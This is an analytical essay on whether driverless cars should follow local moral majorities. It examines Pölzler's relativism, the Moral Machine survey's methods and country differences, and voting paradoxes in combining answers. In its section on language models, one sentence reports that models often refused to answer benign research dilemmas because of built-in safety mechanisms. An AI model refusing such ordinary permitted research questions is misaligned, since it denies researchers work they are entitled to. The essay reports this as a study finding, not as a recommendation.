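Pölzler expects relativistic cars to be adopted faster, especially where passengers' own safety is at stake. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest the reverse for those cases, because participants were reluctant to buy the self-sacrificing cars that most of them called more moral. A relativistic car would follow their moral belief, so it would be the car they were reluctant to buy. Crash dilemmas are rare, but the researchers warn in *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated version of the same study, that such cases are emotionally striking enough to influence the public disproportionately. Pölzler's prediction is more believable in cases like that of the boy and the adult, where the passenger is safe, but faster adoption would give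 universalists the same reason to please residents.

Relativistic cars also have an advantage over cars whose owners choose their own settings, because all relativistic cars in a society would follow the same rules, which matters when cars have to coordinate. Universalist cars would share this advantage, and they would also behave alike on both sides of a border.

The argument from moral uncertainty is more interesting. Universalists disagree about whether utilitarianism, contractualism or some other theory is correct, so a carmaker who picks one runs a high risk of picking the wrong one. If relativism is true, the carmaker only has to find out what most residents believe, which is difficult but possible through research. Pölzler admits that it remains uncertain whether relativism is true.

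The two kinds of uncertainty interact. Suppose a survey misreads the majority 10% of the time, so that if relativism is true, it has a 90% chance of finding the right rule. Suppose also that if universalism is true, the majority has a 50% chance of being right and the carmaker's favourite theory has a 60% chance.

| | Chance of being right if relativism is true | Chance of being right if universalism is true |
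|---|---|---|
| Car follows the local majority | 90% | 50% |
| Car follows the carmaker's favourite theory | 50% | 60% |

A carmaker who thinks relativism has a 30% chance of being true should follow the majority, which has a 62% overall chance of being right (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50%), compared with 57% for the theory. A carmaker who gives relativism a 10% chance should follow the theory, which then has a 59% chance of being right, compared with 54% for the majority. At 20%, the two options are equally likely to be right. Relativism can therefore affect the choice even if the carmaker thinks it is probably false.

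The result depends heavily on how often the majority would be right if universalism were true. If the majority is right as often as the theory, 60% of the time, the carmaker should follow the majority even if relativism is very unlikely. If the majority is right only 20% of the time, as it might be about a group it despises, the carmaker should follow the theory unless relativism is at least 50% likely. The calculation, which treats all mistakes as equally bad, gives a carmaker some reason to consult residents about hard cases, but much less reason to consult them about unpopular minorities.

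The last advantage Pölzler gives for a relativistic car is that it avoids moral colonialism, in which a small part of humanity imposes its moral views on everyone else. He expects countries such as the United States, Germany and Japan to set the rules for most of the world's AVs. People elsewhere might be outraged, or they might refuse to allow the cars and lose the safety benefits.

Lester attributes this worry to the psychologist Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine researchers, though the phrase "moral colonialism" is Lester's own. In the article, Shariff says that carmakers "should be sensitive to the cultural differences" in the places where they sell cars, and he leans towards adjusting each model for its country. But he doesn't want to leave the decision entirely to the public. When Lester asked him about the prejudices in the data, Shariff laughed and said they suggested "that we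 shouldn't leave decisions completely in the hands of the demos".

The objection to colonialism is good, but relativism is an odd basis for it, since relativism doesn't require tolerance. If most people in the carmaker's country believe it is right to export their morality, that belief is as true for them as the objection is for the people who receive the cars. Calling the exporters simply wrong requires a principle that applies to both countries, such as that those who bear the risk should set the rule.

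Someone who accepts that principle can be a universalist about everything else. As Himmelreich points out in Communications of the ACM, a private company may lack the authority to regulate something even if everyone agrees that it is wrong. Volkswagen could have the correct view about the boy and the adult and still have no right to impose it on another country.

### When the majority is prejudiced

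Suppose most people in a society believe that in a crash, cars should always favour white people over people of colour, or men over women. According to simple relativism, cars there morally ought to do so. Pölzler calls this implication the most obvious objection to the relativistic car, and many people will think it is enough to reject the idea.

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise a related objection to using the Moral Machine's data. They argue that something is not ethical just because people believe it is. If a culture gives less value to members of a minority, a car that follows its preferences will too. Designers may try to avoid this by leaving race out of the survey, but that is an ethical choice the data can't justify. They say the result is bad anthropology, because it omits real prejudices, and bad ethics, because it accepts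 the remaining preferences without examining them.

A relativist can answer that her inference from "is" to "ought" relies on a further premise, that whatever most people in a society believe is right is right in that society. This premise makes the inference valid, but it needs a defence, and examples such as slavery count strongly against it. Sepielli argues in *More on Relativism* that relativism is itself a thesis in normative ethics, the part of ethics concerned with what people ought to do. If so, relativists can't present it as a neutral description of how morality works, and have to argue for it against rivals such as utilitarianism.

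Pölzler replies that the objection concerns whether relativism is true, not whether the car would have bad practical consequences. He thinks it has little weight as a practical worry. People in a prejudiced society would accept cars programmed with its prejudices, so the prejudice would not slow the cars' introduction. Perhaps few societies want strongly racist or sexist cars, and in the Moral Machine study every group of countries on average favoured women over men. Human rights law would sometimes prevent the worst results.

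This is the weakest part of his paper. The people the car values less would be more likely to die in a crash, and that is a consequence even if their neighbours approve. A car that favours women over men also discriminates by sex, so the Moral Machine's result is an example of the problem. Lester reports that players in countries with high economic inequality were more likely to spare a business executive than a homeless person. Human rights law may well stop carmakers from acting on such preferences. But if simple relativism is true and most people in those countries believe the executive should live, the law would prevent cars from doing what they morally ought to do.

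Udo Di Fabio, a former German constitutional judge who headed his government's commission on AV ethics, told Lester that people shouldn't give in to such biases in decisions about life and death. He said that Germans are particularly sensitive about this because of a past in which people were divided up and sorted. That history is a warning to any country. A relativist could say that the German view is right for Germans, but it would be strange if the history mattered only where people had already learned from it.

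### The reformer who is wrong by definition

If 60% of a country's residents think cars should favour executives over homeless people, then on Pölzler's definition a campaigner there who says this is wrong is mistaken. If she persuades a fifth of that majority, only 48% will still disagree with her, and if everyone else agrees with her, her statement will become true, even though nothing about homeless people or crashes has changed. The definition therefore implies that she was mistaken until she had persuaded enough people, and that persuading them changed what is right.

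The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better answer for relativists, which is that moral truth could depend on what a society's fundamental standards imply rather than what its members currently think about each case. If most residents also believe that every life has equal worth, the campaigner can argue that favouring executives is inconsistent with their own values, and she may have been right all along. Opponents of slavery in the United States could make a similar argument before the Civil War.

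If relativists reply this way, however, a survey about executives and homeless people would no longer settle what a relativistic car should do, because the majority might have misunderstood its own standards. Someone would have to identify those standards and work out what they imply, and people would disagree about both. Relativists can then accept that the reformer may be right, but they lose much of the certainty that Pölzler counted as an advantage.

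It also doesn't help a reformer who rejects the fundamental standards themselves. Relativists could say that the authoritative standards are those that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. But if a reasonable and well-informed outsider sees a flaw in a standard, it's hard to say why her judgement shouldn't count too. Once relativists count the judgement of all reasonable people, their view is close to universalism.

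The reformer might instead belong to a different group, such as a religious minority, and her view might be true relative to that group. This may be a reasonable view of how she should live, but it doesn't help a programmer, because the car can't use one rule for the majority and another for the minority when both are crossing the same street.

### Tampering with the answers

Di Fabio also worries about who would control the settings. He told Lester that he could imagine China wanting cars to favour people with high scores in its social-credit system, which rates citizens on their civic behaviour. Pölzler adds that rich people might bribe officials or carmakers to make the cars safer for their own families.

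Pölzler accepts that a relativistic car would be easier to tamper with than a universalist one. Moral beliefs change, so the relativistic car's settings would need regular updates, and each update would be an opportunity to make an illegitimate change. If a universalist car behaved differently in two countries, an inspector would know that something was wrong. She would expect a relativistic car's behaviour to differ, so she would have to check the difference against the survey. A government could influence the survey by changing a few words in the questions, choosing who answers them or inventing the results. Publishing the questions, the data and the car's settings would make this harder, but an autocratic government might not allow it.

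A government could also try to change what people believe. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, studied a dilemma in which a driverless car sacrifices its passenger to save more people, and found evidence that the law can influence people's moral intuitions about it. If a government wanted cars to favour high scorers, it could pass a law requiring this, wait for opinion to shift, and then hold an honest survey. The beliefs would be real, so simple relativism gives no reason to call the new rule wrong.

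Moral beliefs always have causes, and a law may change someone's mind by giving her a good reason. To separate persuasion from manipulation, a relativist needs a standard for how people should form their beliefs. If that standard is also whatever the majority believes, the government can influence it too.

### Wong's limits on moral truth

Pölzler thinks the most plausible reply to the prejudice objection is to combine relativism with some universal limits. He takes the idea from David Wong, a philosopher at Duke University, who calls his view pluralistic relativism. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) describes a "bounded plurality" of moralities, meaning that more than one morality can be true, but not every morality that a society accepts is true.

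Wong bases his limits on the function of morality. According to a review of his earlier book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he takes that function to be promoting social cooperation and helping individuals flourish. Human nature restricts how a morality can do this. For example, because people are partly self-interested, any adequate morality has to include some norm of returning good for good. But societies within these limits may share values such as individual rights and the good of the community and still rank them differently. Wong thinks the ranking a society accepts helps determine what is morally true there.

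For a car, this would mean checking a proposed rule against the universal limits before asking residents about it. Pölzler suggests that sparing the boy and sparing the adult could both pass, so societies could rightly choose differently, but that a rule that always favoured men or white people would fail everywhere.

Wong doesn't show how the limits produce these results, but the norm of returning good for good may help explain them. Old people who lose out under a rule favouring the young benefited from it when they were young themselves. A rule favouring white people gives nothing back to the people it puts at risk. The norm is less helpful with Di Fabio's example. A Chinese official could say that people with high scores have done more for others, and that sparing them returns good for good. Wong's defenders would have to explain why that isn't the kind of return he means, and a local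 survey couldn't settle the question.

How much universalism this lets back in therefore depends on the case. The limits settle the question when the majority is prejudiced, but they can't decide between two options that both fall within them. Someone also has to set the limits, and cultures may disagree about those too. According to the review, Mahayana Buddhists believe everyone can overcome self-interest completely, which challenges Wong's view of human nature.

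A universalist might accept all of this and deny that it is relativism. The one true morality could permit cars to spare either the boy or the adult, and leave each society to choose. Engineers would then program cars exactly as they would on Wong's view. The difference appears only if a carmaker ignores the local choice. Suppose it sells a car that spares the adult in a country where most people believe it is right to spare the boy. For Wong, sparing the adult is wrong there. This universalist would say that sparing the adult is permissible in itself, and that the carmaker's only fault was to override the people entitled to decide.

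Wong also thinks every adequate morality will include what he calls accommodation, which means trying to live peacefully with people who hold different moral views, learn from them and compromise where possible. Russia and China could apply this at their border by agreeing on an intermediate weight for youth. That would suit drivers who cross often, but neither country's cars would follow exactly what its own people believe.

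### What counts as a moral belief

Pölzler leaves open what counts as a society or a majority. He also leaves open what "moral" and "belief" mean, which would be a problem even in a small country where everyone agreed.

Philosophers dispute what makes a belief moral. Some think that moral beliefs must be about harms and benefits, others that they make demands on people regardless of what those people want. A resident who says that the car should hit the boy may think he lost some of his claim to protection by ignoring the signal. Or she may like people to follow rules, or see the signal as a useful convention with no moral importance. She would tick the same box in each case, although only her moral beliefs are supposed to count.

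It is also unclear whether "belief" means a gut reaction or a considered judgement. Suppose 70% of residents say at first glance that the car should spare the boy, but after a day of discussing traffic signals and the adult's right of way, 55% say it should spare the adult. The relativistic car needs to follow one of these majorities, and Pölzler's definition of relativism doesn't determine which.

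Gut reactions are easier to collect than considered beliefs, but it's hard to see why a car should follow them in matters of life and death. In a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the critic Etienne objects that people answering such questions react at first sight instead of reasoning about what is right, and that adding up uninformed beliefs does not produce reasoned knowledge. A relativist who counts gut reactions can consistently reply that there is nothing further to know, because the reactions themselves make the rule right. But then residents who changed their minds after a day's discussion would have moved away from the truth.

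Considered judgements are a more attractive basis, but few residents have thought carefully about crash dilemmas. Engineers would need to know what people would believe if they did, and someone would have to decide how much information and discussion is enough. If Russians and Chinese people agreed about the boy after careful thought, the car would no longer need to change its settings at the border. If they still disagreed, that would be better evidence for relativism than their first reactions are.

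## Measuring what societies believe about crash choices

Programming a car by the shared-belief standard requires finding out what a society believes. The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, the online study from which Pölzler took the case of the boy and the adult. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere opened the website in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made on the site by December 2017.

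People found the site on their own rather than being sampled by the researchers. They could use it in any of ten languages and, after playing, share a summary of their choices on social media, which presumably brought in their friends.

### How the game worked

Each dilemma shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. One picture shows who dies if the car stays on course, and another shows who dies if it swerves. The player clicks one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The group that dies in each picture has one to five characters from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Players can open a written description, but by default they see only the pictures.

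A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test each of six attributes twice: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Three other attributes vary at random in all 12: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The software can generate about 26 million such dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

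The researchers varied many attributes at once so they could estimate the effect of each one separately, a method called conjoint analysis. Suppose players face 1,000 dilemmas with a younger group on one side and an older group on the other, and spare the younger group in 745 of them. The younger group survives 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%, a difference of 0.49, which is called the average marginal component effect of age. The two groups have the green signal about equally often, so the signal can't explain the difference.

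*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The last column shows each effect as an approximate share of choices, calculated by adding one to the effect and halving the result.

| Players tended to spare | Effect | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75% |
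| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

These are averages over choices, not the share of people who hold a view. The "status" category compares executives with homeless people, and "younger" can mean a child facing an adult or an adult facing an elderly person. In dilemmas with a single character on one side, a girl was 15 percentage points more likely to survive than an adult, and players spared a criminal less often than a dog.

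The table ranks age above legality, which seems to favour the boy crossing on red over the adult crossing on green, but this ranking depends on how the researchers designed the game. For most of the study, every dilemma about age set a younger group against an older one. The team later added a few dilemmas in which the two groups were alike, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues estimate in their supplement that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, species, sex, fitness and status, and increase the effect of legality. The effect of age would then be about 0.25, well below that of legality.

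The researchers reasonably excluded the extra dilemmas because they thought including them would make the comparison between attributes unfair. As a result, comparing two numbers in the table is not a good way to settle the boy's case. It would be better to use the team's public data to look only at dilemmas in which a child crosses illegally and an adult crosses legally.

### How much countries differ

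Two of the researchers described the results in almost opposite ways. Edmond Awad told MIT News that "the main preferences were to some degree universally agreed upon", though their strength varied. Iyad Rahwan said the data show "there are no universal rules", according to Maxmen's Nature news article, *Self-driving car dilemmas reveal that moral choices are not universal*.

Both statements rest on the same comparison. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 players, calculated the nine effects for each, and used an algorithm to group countries with similar results. It found three clusters:

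- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, including Russia.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as China, Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

Players in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for the young. Those in the Southern cluster had stronger preferences for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

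The clusters match culture fairly well. The researchers divided the countries into nine groups instead of three and compared these with the nine regions of a well-known map of cultural values. In that comparison, 59% of countries belonged to the most common region in their group, far more than with random grouping. But the algorithm also produced some surprising groupings, putting Vietnam with the United States and Britain, and Brazil with Russia and Poland.

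The clusters show little about the size of the differences, because before grouping the countries the team rescaled the nine effects so that each varied equally across countries. The tiny preference for staying on course therefore counted as much as the large preference for humans over pets.

The differences between countries look much smaller in the original numbers. In the supplement's plots, the effect of age ranges from roughly 0.4 to roughly 0.6, which means that players spared the younger group about 70% of the time in some countries and about 80% in others. The effect of numbers covers a similar range. The effects of status and sex vary more, from about 0.2 to 0.5 for status and from close to zero to about 0.3 for sex.

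Pölzler's car, driving from Russia into China, would therefore move between two societies that both prefer to spare the young. The difference in how strongly they prefer this would matter only when sparing the young conflicts with something else, such as the right of way.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine's public country scores as a benchmark for robots that run on language models. These scores are rescaled so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. For sparing more people, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japan's zero means only that its preference was the weakest of 117 countries, not that Japanese players didn't care how many people died. If the original effects run from about 0.4 to 0.6, Japanese players still spared the larger group about 70% of the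 time, some seven percentage points less often than Americans.

### Institutions and inequality

Awad and colleagues also checked whether the differences between countries were related to other national characteristics. They used rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the countries in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| National characteristic | Preference for sparing | Correlation |
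|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More people | 0.50 |
| Individualism | The young | 0.43 |
| Income inequality | Higher status | 0.41 |
| GDP per person | Legal crossers | 0.34 |
| Rule of law | Legal crossers | 0.30 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Women | 0.29 |

These relationships are moderate or weak. A one-standard-deviation stronger rule of law is associated with an effect of legality that is only 3.4 percentage points larger. Still, random clicking would not produce this pattern, and the researchers reasonably take it as a sign that the game measures real differences between countries.

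"The Moral Machine Experiment" suggests that players in countries with weak institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers because they are used to seeing people break rules without punishment. If so, local practice has shaped local belief, and a car that follows shared belief will indirectly follow some of the habits that this standard was supposed to correct.

Awad and colleagues point out that rich people may be overrepresented among the players, especially in very unequal countries. The correlation between inequality and the preference for sparing executives could therefore partly reflect who was playing. Someone who wanted to program cars in Brazil by Brazilian beliefs would need to rule that out first.

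### Who played

About 70% of the players who gave their sex were men. Most players who answered the survey questions were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues argue that the sample resembles the people most interested in driverless cars, who are likely to use them first. Such a sample may be useful to a carmaker, but the shared-belief standard concerns everyone in a society, including pedestrians who have never heard of the game.

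The team tried to correct for this in the United States by weighting American players to match census data on age, sex, income and education. The effects hardly changed, apart from the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. None of the six personal characteristics in the survey reversed any preference. For example, men and women both spared women more often, though the preference was stronger among women. A more balanced sample would therefore probably change the size of the main effects more than their direction.

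Weighting assumes that people who played resemble people of the same age, sex, income and education who didn't. A 65-year-old woman who seeks out an online game about fatal car crashes may not think like other women her age. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also did not weight the responses from the other 129 countries.

National results are also much less reliable for countries with few players than for the United States, which had hundreds of thousands. The smallest national sample in the analysis had 101 players. If each finished one session, they made about 200 choices about age, and chance alone could shift the result by about six percentage points either way. That is more than half the gap between the countries with the weakest and strongest preferences for the young.

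### Adding an option to treat people equally

In the Moral Machine, a player who thinks age shouldn't matter can't say so. She has to choose whether the car kills the child or the old man, and the study counts her choice as evidence about age preferences, whatever her reason.

In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested the effect of giving people a third option, in experiments described by Paulo and colleagues. The first experiment asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. Participants given two options overwhelmingly preferred to save children and larger groups. Others could also choose to have the car treat both sides equally.

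| | Save children over the elderly | Treat them equally | Save more people over fewer | Treat them equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, two options | 96.1% | Not offered | 99.6% | Not offered |
| Study 1, three options | 22.2% | 77.3% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Study 2, three options | 38.8% | 61.1% | 81.6% | 17.9% |

In the first study, the equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die if they chose it. Bigman and Gray fixed the wording in a second study, with 843 Americans. Equality became less popular but was still by far the most common choice on age, while a large majority now wanted to save more people.

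Awad and colleagues replied with previously unpublished data. After playing, some participants saw sliders showing how much each attribute had mattered in their choices, and they could correct them. Of 585,531 people, more than 99% moved at least one slider. They could have set the age slider to the middle to treat children and the elderly equally, and many moved it in that direction, but the preference for the young remained strong. They did choose the middle for some attributes with weak effects, such as sex.

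This reply is only partly convincing. Paulo and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to stay consistent with the choices they had just made. A slider that starts near "save the young" also encourages small adjustments, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants chose an option from scratch. The preference for saving more people appears with both methods. The preference for the young depends heavily on how researchers ask about it, so it is a poor basis for a rule about whom to kill.

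It is also unclear what participants meant by equal treatment. Bigman and Gray seem to have had in mind a car that ignores personal characteristics and stays on course, but others might picture a coin toss. In the case of the boy and the adult, staying on course kills the boy, while a coin toss gives each of them an even chance. When one group is larger, a coin toss would kill the larger group half the time, though only 0.3% of participants in Bigman and Gray's studies said they wanted to save fewer people.

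Paulo and colleagues report that people generally want cars to treat everyone equally, except that they want cars to consider whether pedestrians are obeying the law. If most people want cars to ignore age but not the signal, a car following their beliefs should spare an adult crossing legally over a child crossing against the signal. The averages in the Moral Machine suggest that it should spare the child.

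### What a click shows about moral belief

Awad and colleagues describe players as choosing the outcome they find "preferable" or "most acceptable", and the question on the screen is what the car "should" do. None of these is quite the same as asking what is morally right. A player may spare an executive instead of a homeless man only because the game requires an answer and she sees no other basis for choosing. The slider data give reason for caution, because players who spared women more often than men tended to want the sexes treated equally when asked directly.

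The cases are also unrealistic. Players know for certain who will die and who everyone is, whereas a real car can't tell that a pedestrian is a criminal. The virtual-reality studies suggest that a more vivid presentation has little effect on choices between crash victims, but these studies simplify the situation in the same way.

Paulo and colleagues partly defend such cases, arguing that what matters is how people's answers change from one case to the next. If players respond differently when only the pedestrian signal changes, the signal matters to them, even if nobody will ever face either crash. Since the Moral Machine uses a series of dilemmas, its researchers could use this defence "at least in principle", perhaps after small changes to the design. Paulo and colleagues conclude that such studies, despite their faults, have a role in regulating crash dilemmas.

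The defence works better for identifying which factors matter than for measuring how much they matter. A car needs weights for these factors, and people might give youth less weight if the car had identified a child with only 60% confidence. The design is also not ideal for comparing cases, because with 26 million dilemmas a player almost never sees two that differ in only one respect. The contrasts therefore come from averages across many people.

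Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, raises a more basic doubt by comparing the footbridge case with one in which someone can redirect the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Most people think redirecting it is permissible but pushing the man is wrong, and it is hard to find a difference that justifies the two verdicts. Königs thinks it more plausible that these reactions don't track anything morally important than that they reflect a sound moral principle philosophers have yet to find.

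Königs concludes that people working on driverless cars should discount intuitions about particular crashes and rely on more general judgements, such as whether a person's hair colour could ever matter. He is concerned with what is actually right, but his advice is also useful for surveys that serve the shared-belief standard, which only have to measure what people believe. People who would reject the rule "kill the homeless person first" don't really believe in it, even if their survey choices follow it. Bigman and Gray's question about how to program cars is closer to the general judgements Königs recommends, and it produced very different results on age.

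A survey could improve on both by asking people about particular cases and about general rules, showing them where their answers conflict, and letting them revise either. Such a survey would take much longer than a game, and far fewer than two million people would do it.

### Human rights and public acceptance

Some objections, including one from human rights law, would remain even if the Moral Machine measured belief perfectly. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in how people enjoy their rights. Suppose surveys led one country to program its cars always to hit the older person, and another always to hit the child. In an unplanned crash, each victim would have had some chance of surviving. Either program would remove that chance from a whole class of people, with the state's permission.

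This is a strong argument against turning preferences about age, sex or status directly into rules. It applies less clearly to saving the larger number, since anybody might be in the smaller group. The objection concerns what a government may do with people's beliefs and doesn't show that the survey got those beliefs wrong, since a society can sincerely believe in a rule that violates human rights.

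In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) argue that the game does harm. They think its narrow range of cases makes saving the most lives look like the whole of morality, so players conclude that a moral car would sacrifice their families and become reluctant to buy one. That would delay safer cars and lead to more deaths, the same danger that Bonnefon and colleagues saw in a mandate.

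Furey and Hill's counterexamples are cases the game leaves out. In one, you can save five strangers only by diverting a trolley towards your own four children, and most people think you may refuse. In another, a car must hit either a vehicle whose passenger is wearing a seat belt or one whose passenger isn't. Minimising deaths would mean hitting the passenger with the belt, because she is more likely to survive, but that seems to punish her for being careful. Furey and Hill argue that once people consider such cases, the car they think is moral and the car they would buy are much the same.

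Furey and Hill's seat-belt case is a good one, but the game isn't as narrow as they claim. It includes people who cross illegally, so it also covers recklessness, and players were less likely to spare them. The software also randomised the order of the cases, which Furey and Hill say the project ignores, and the researchers found similar effects at each of the 13 positions. Furey and Hill's complaint about ambiguous pictures is fairer. Some of their relatives couldn't tell whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient, and they chose differently as a result. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among players who had opened the written description, so confusion over the pictures may have made some preferences look weaker than they were.

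Furey and Hill's evidence that the game harms public acceptance is that it is extremely popular and ranked at or near the top of Google searches about the ethics of driverless cars. This shows that the game got attention, but not that it made players less willing to buy a driverless car. An experiment could test this by asking people about buying one before and after they play, and comparing them with people who played something else.

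### Asking language models instead

Several later studies have put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Running a model costs far less than surveying a country, so researchers may be tempted to use one instead, especially in countries where few people have answered.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, a 2024 paper, presented the dilemmas in languages including Arabic, English, German and Spanish. Its prompt told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to answer with a 1 or a 2. The researchers matched each language to the countries where people speak it, and those countries to the Moral Machine's three clusters. This kind of test can show whether a model's choices change with the language, but not what people in a particular country believe, because countries that share a language can be in different clusters. Spain is in the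 Western cluster, for example, while most Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America are in the Southern one. The prompt, like the Moral Machine game, also gave no option to treat people equally.

*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate human behaviour, comes closer to replacing a survey. Its prompt describes the model as a user of the Moral Machine website, and it uses the answers of 492,921 real players, sorted by country. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) studies how a model's answers depend on the persona it is given.

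*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer these dilemmas because of their built-in safety mechanisms. These refusals result from how companies trained the models, so counting them as support for treating everyone equally would be a mistake.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models match human preferences more closely. The improvement follows a power law, so each doubling of model size reduces the mismatch by about the same percentage.

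There are at least two explanations for this. Larger models may have a better general grasp of how people judge such cases, or they may have learned more from the many articles about the Moral Machine, whose main results have been public since 2018. A model that has memorized the results will do well on this test but may do badly on a question nobody has asked before.

A model can also match the data closely on average without telling countries apart. Players in different countries spared the younger group roughly 70% to 80% of the time, so a model that predicted 75% everywhere would be off by about five percentage points at most. It would look accurate, but it would be no use for deciding whether a car should change its settings at a border.

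Even a model that perfectly predicted every country's results would only be predicting how the people who played, most of them young men, answered a question without an equality option. To find out whether models could replace surveys, researchers would have to run a new survey with representative samples in several countries and have the models predict the answers before anyone published them. If the predictions were good, models could help choose and word questions for later surveys. Residents could still reasonably object if a government set the rules for their streets without asking any of them.

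## Turning many people's answers into one rule

The shared-belief standard has to start from the same individual beliefs as the individual-belief standard, because only individuals can answer a survey. But it combines those beliefs into one rule for every car, so an owner's belief counts as one among millions and no longer controls her own car. Someone has to decide how to combine the answers, and two reasonable methods can produce different rules from the same answers.

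### Who gets a vote

Pölzler argues that a car should follow the society where it is driving because the lives of people there depend on its program. This reason covers visitors as well as citizens and other residents, and counting visitors can change the result. Suppose a seaside town has 10,000 residents and, in August, 15,000 visitors. 60% of the residents want cars to spare a boy who crosses against the signal, while 70% of the visitors want them to spare an adult who crosses legally. Residents alone would choose to spare the boy by 6,000 to 4,000, but residents and visitors together would choose to spare the adult by 14,500 to 10,500.

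Taken strictly, the reason would also give a cycle courier more votes than someone who rarely leaves the house. It would give the boy a vote too, though he is probably too young for any survey. A government would probably ask adult residents, because it can find them and they have to live with the rule all year. That seems sensible, but relativism doesn't require it.

### Where one culture ends

A "culture" could be one of the Moral Machine's clusters of countries or a region as small as Bavaria or South Carolina. Pölzler leaves the definition open but points out how much depends on it. If cultures are clusters, a car needs only two settings for how much weight to give youth, one for the Eastern cluster and one for everywhere else. If cultures are small regions, the car may need thousands of settings.

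The choice of boundary can also reverse the majority. Suppose 80% of the 2 million people in one region would spare the boy, but only 40% of the 8 million in the rest of the country would. Nationally, 4.8 million people out of 10 million would spare him, so the majority favours the adult. The region's residents belong to both societies, and on Pölzler's definition of relativism, sparing the boy would be right if the region is the relevant society and wrong if the country is.

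Crash rules could follow the borders of traffic law, which an AV has to recognise anyway. But American states write their own traffic codes, while Germany has one for the whole country, so South Carolina would get its own crash rule and Bavaria wouldn't, however distinctive Bavarian morality is. Such an arbitrary border is less of a problem for a carmaker than for a relativist who thinks that the moral truth changes there.

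### How large a majority

Pölzler also asks whether a belief should need more than a simple majority to count as dominant. If 60% of residents would spare the boy, a simple majority rule spares him. If the threshold is two-thirds, neither side reaches it, and the car falls back on its default. If that default is to brake and stay in its lane, the car hits the boy, which is what the other 40% wanted. A high threshold therefore favors the default, whatever it is, and the designers have to choose that default without a dominant belief to guide them.

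More options make a majority harder to find. If 40% would spare the boy, 35% would spare the adult and 25% would toss a coin, the largest group is still a minority. A car that followed that group would do something 60% of residents think it shouldn't.

### Three rules, each with a majority against it

Pölzler assumes that a society can't have more than one dominant belief about what a car should do in a particular situation, and infers that all relativistic cars there would run the same algorithm. He is right if the car has two options and a simple majority decides, because more than half the population can't hold each of two opposing beliefs. But engineers often have to choose among more than two options, especially when choosing general rules.

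Suppose the residents of a country fall into three equal groups, which rank three crash rules as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Spare the younger | Spare whoever crosses legally | Stay in lane |
| Group 2 | Spare whoever crosses legally | Stay in lane | Spare the younger |
| Group 3 | Stay in lane | Spare the younger | Spare whoever crosses legally |

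All three rankings make sense. People in Group 1 care most about the years of life at stake. Those in Group 2 want the choice to follow the law, and they find age discrimination worse than a car that makes no choice. Those in Group 3 would rather the car didn't choose at all, but if it must, they don't want it to kill someone for jaywalking.

A two-thirds majority prefers the age rule to the legality rule (groups 1 and 3), the legality rule to staying in lane (groups 1 and 2), and staying in lane to the age rule (groups 2 and 3). This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. Whichever rule the government picks, there is another that two-thirds of the country prefers.

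Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because whoever sets the order decides the result. If people first choose between age and legality, age wins and then loses to staying in lane. If they first choose between legality and staying in lane, legality wins and then loses to age. The rule left out of the first vote always wins the second.

Pölzler's assumption technically holds, because no rule is the first choice of more than a third of the country. But the car's rule has to come from one dominant belief, and this country has none. If people think that every rule except their favourite is wrong, two-thirds of the country considers each of the three rules wrong, and a relativist would have to say that the car acts wrongly whatever it does.

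The result can also depend on whether the government asks people about rules or about cases. In the case of the boy and the adult, Groups 2 and 3 would both keep the car in its lane, killing the boy and sparing the adult, so two-thirds of people would spare the adult. Yet two-thirds also prefer the age rule, which would spare the boy, to the legality rule.

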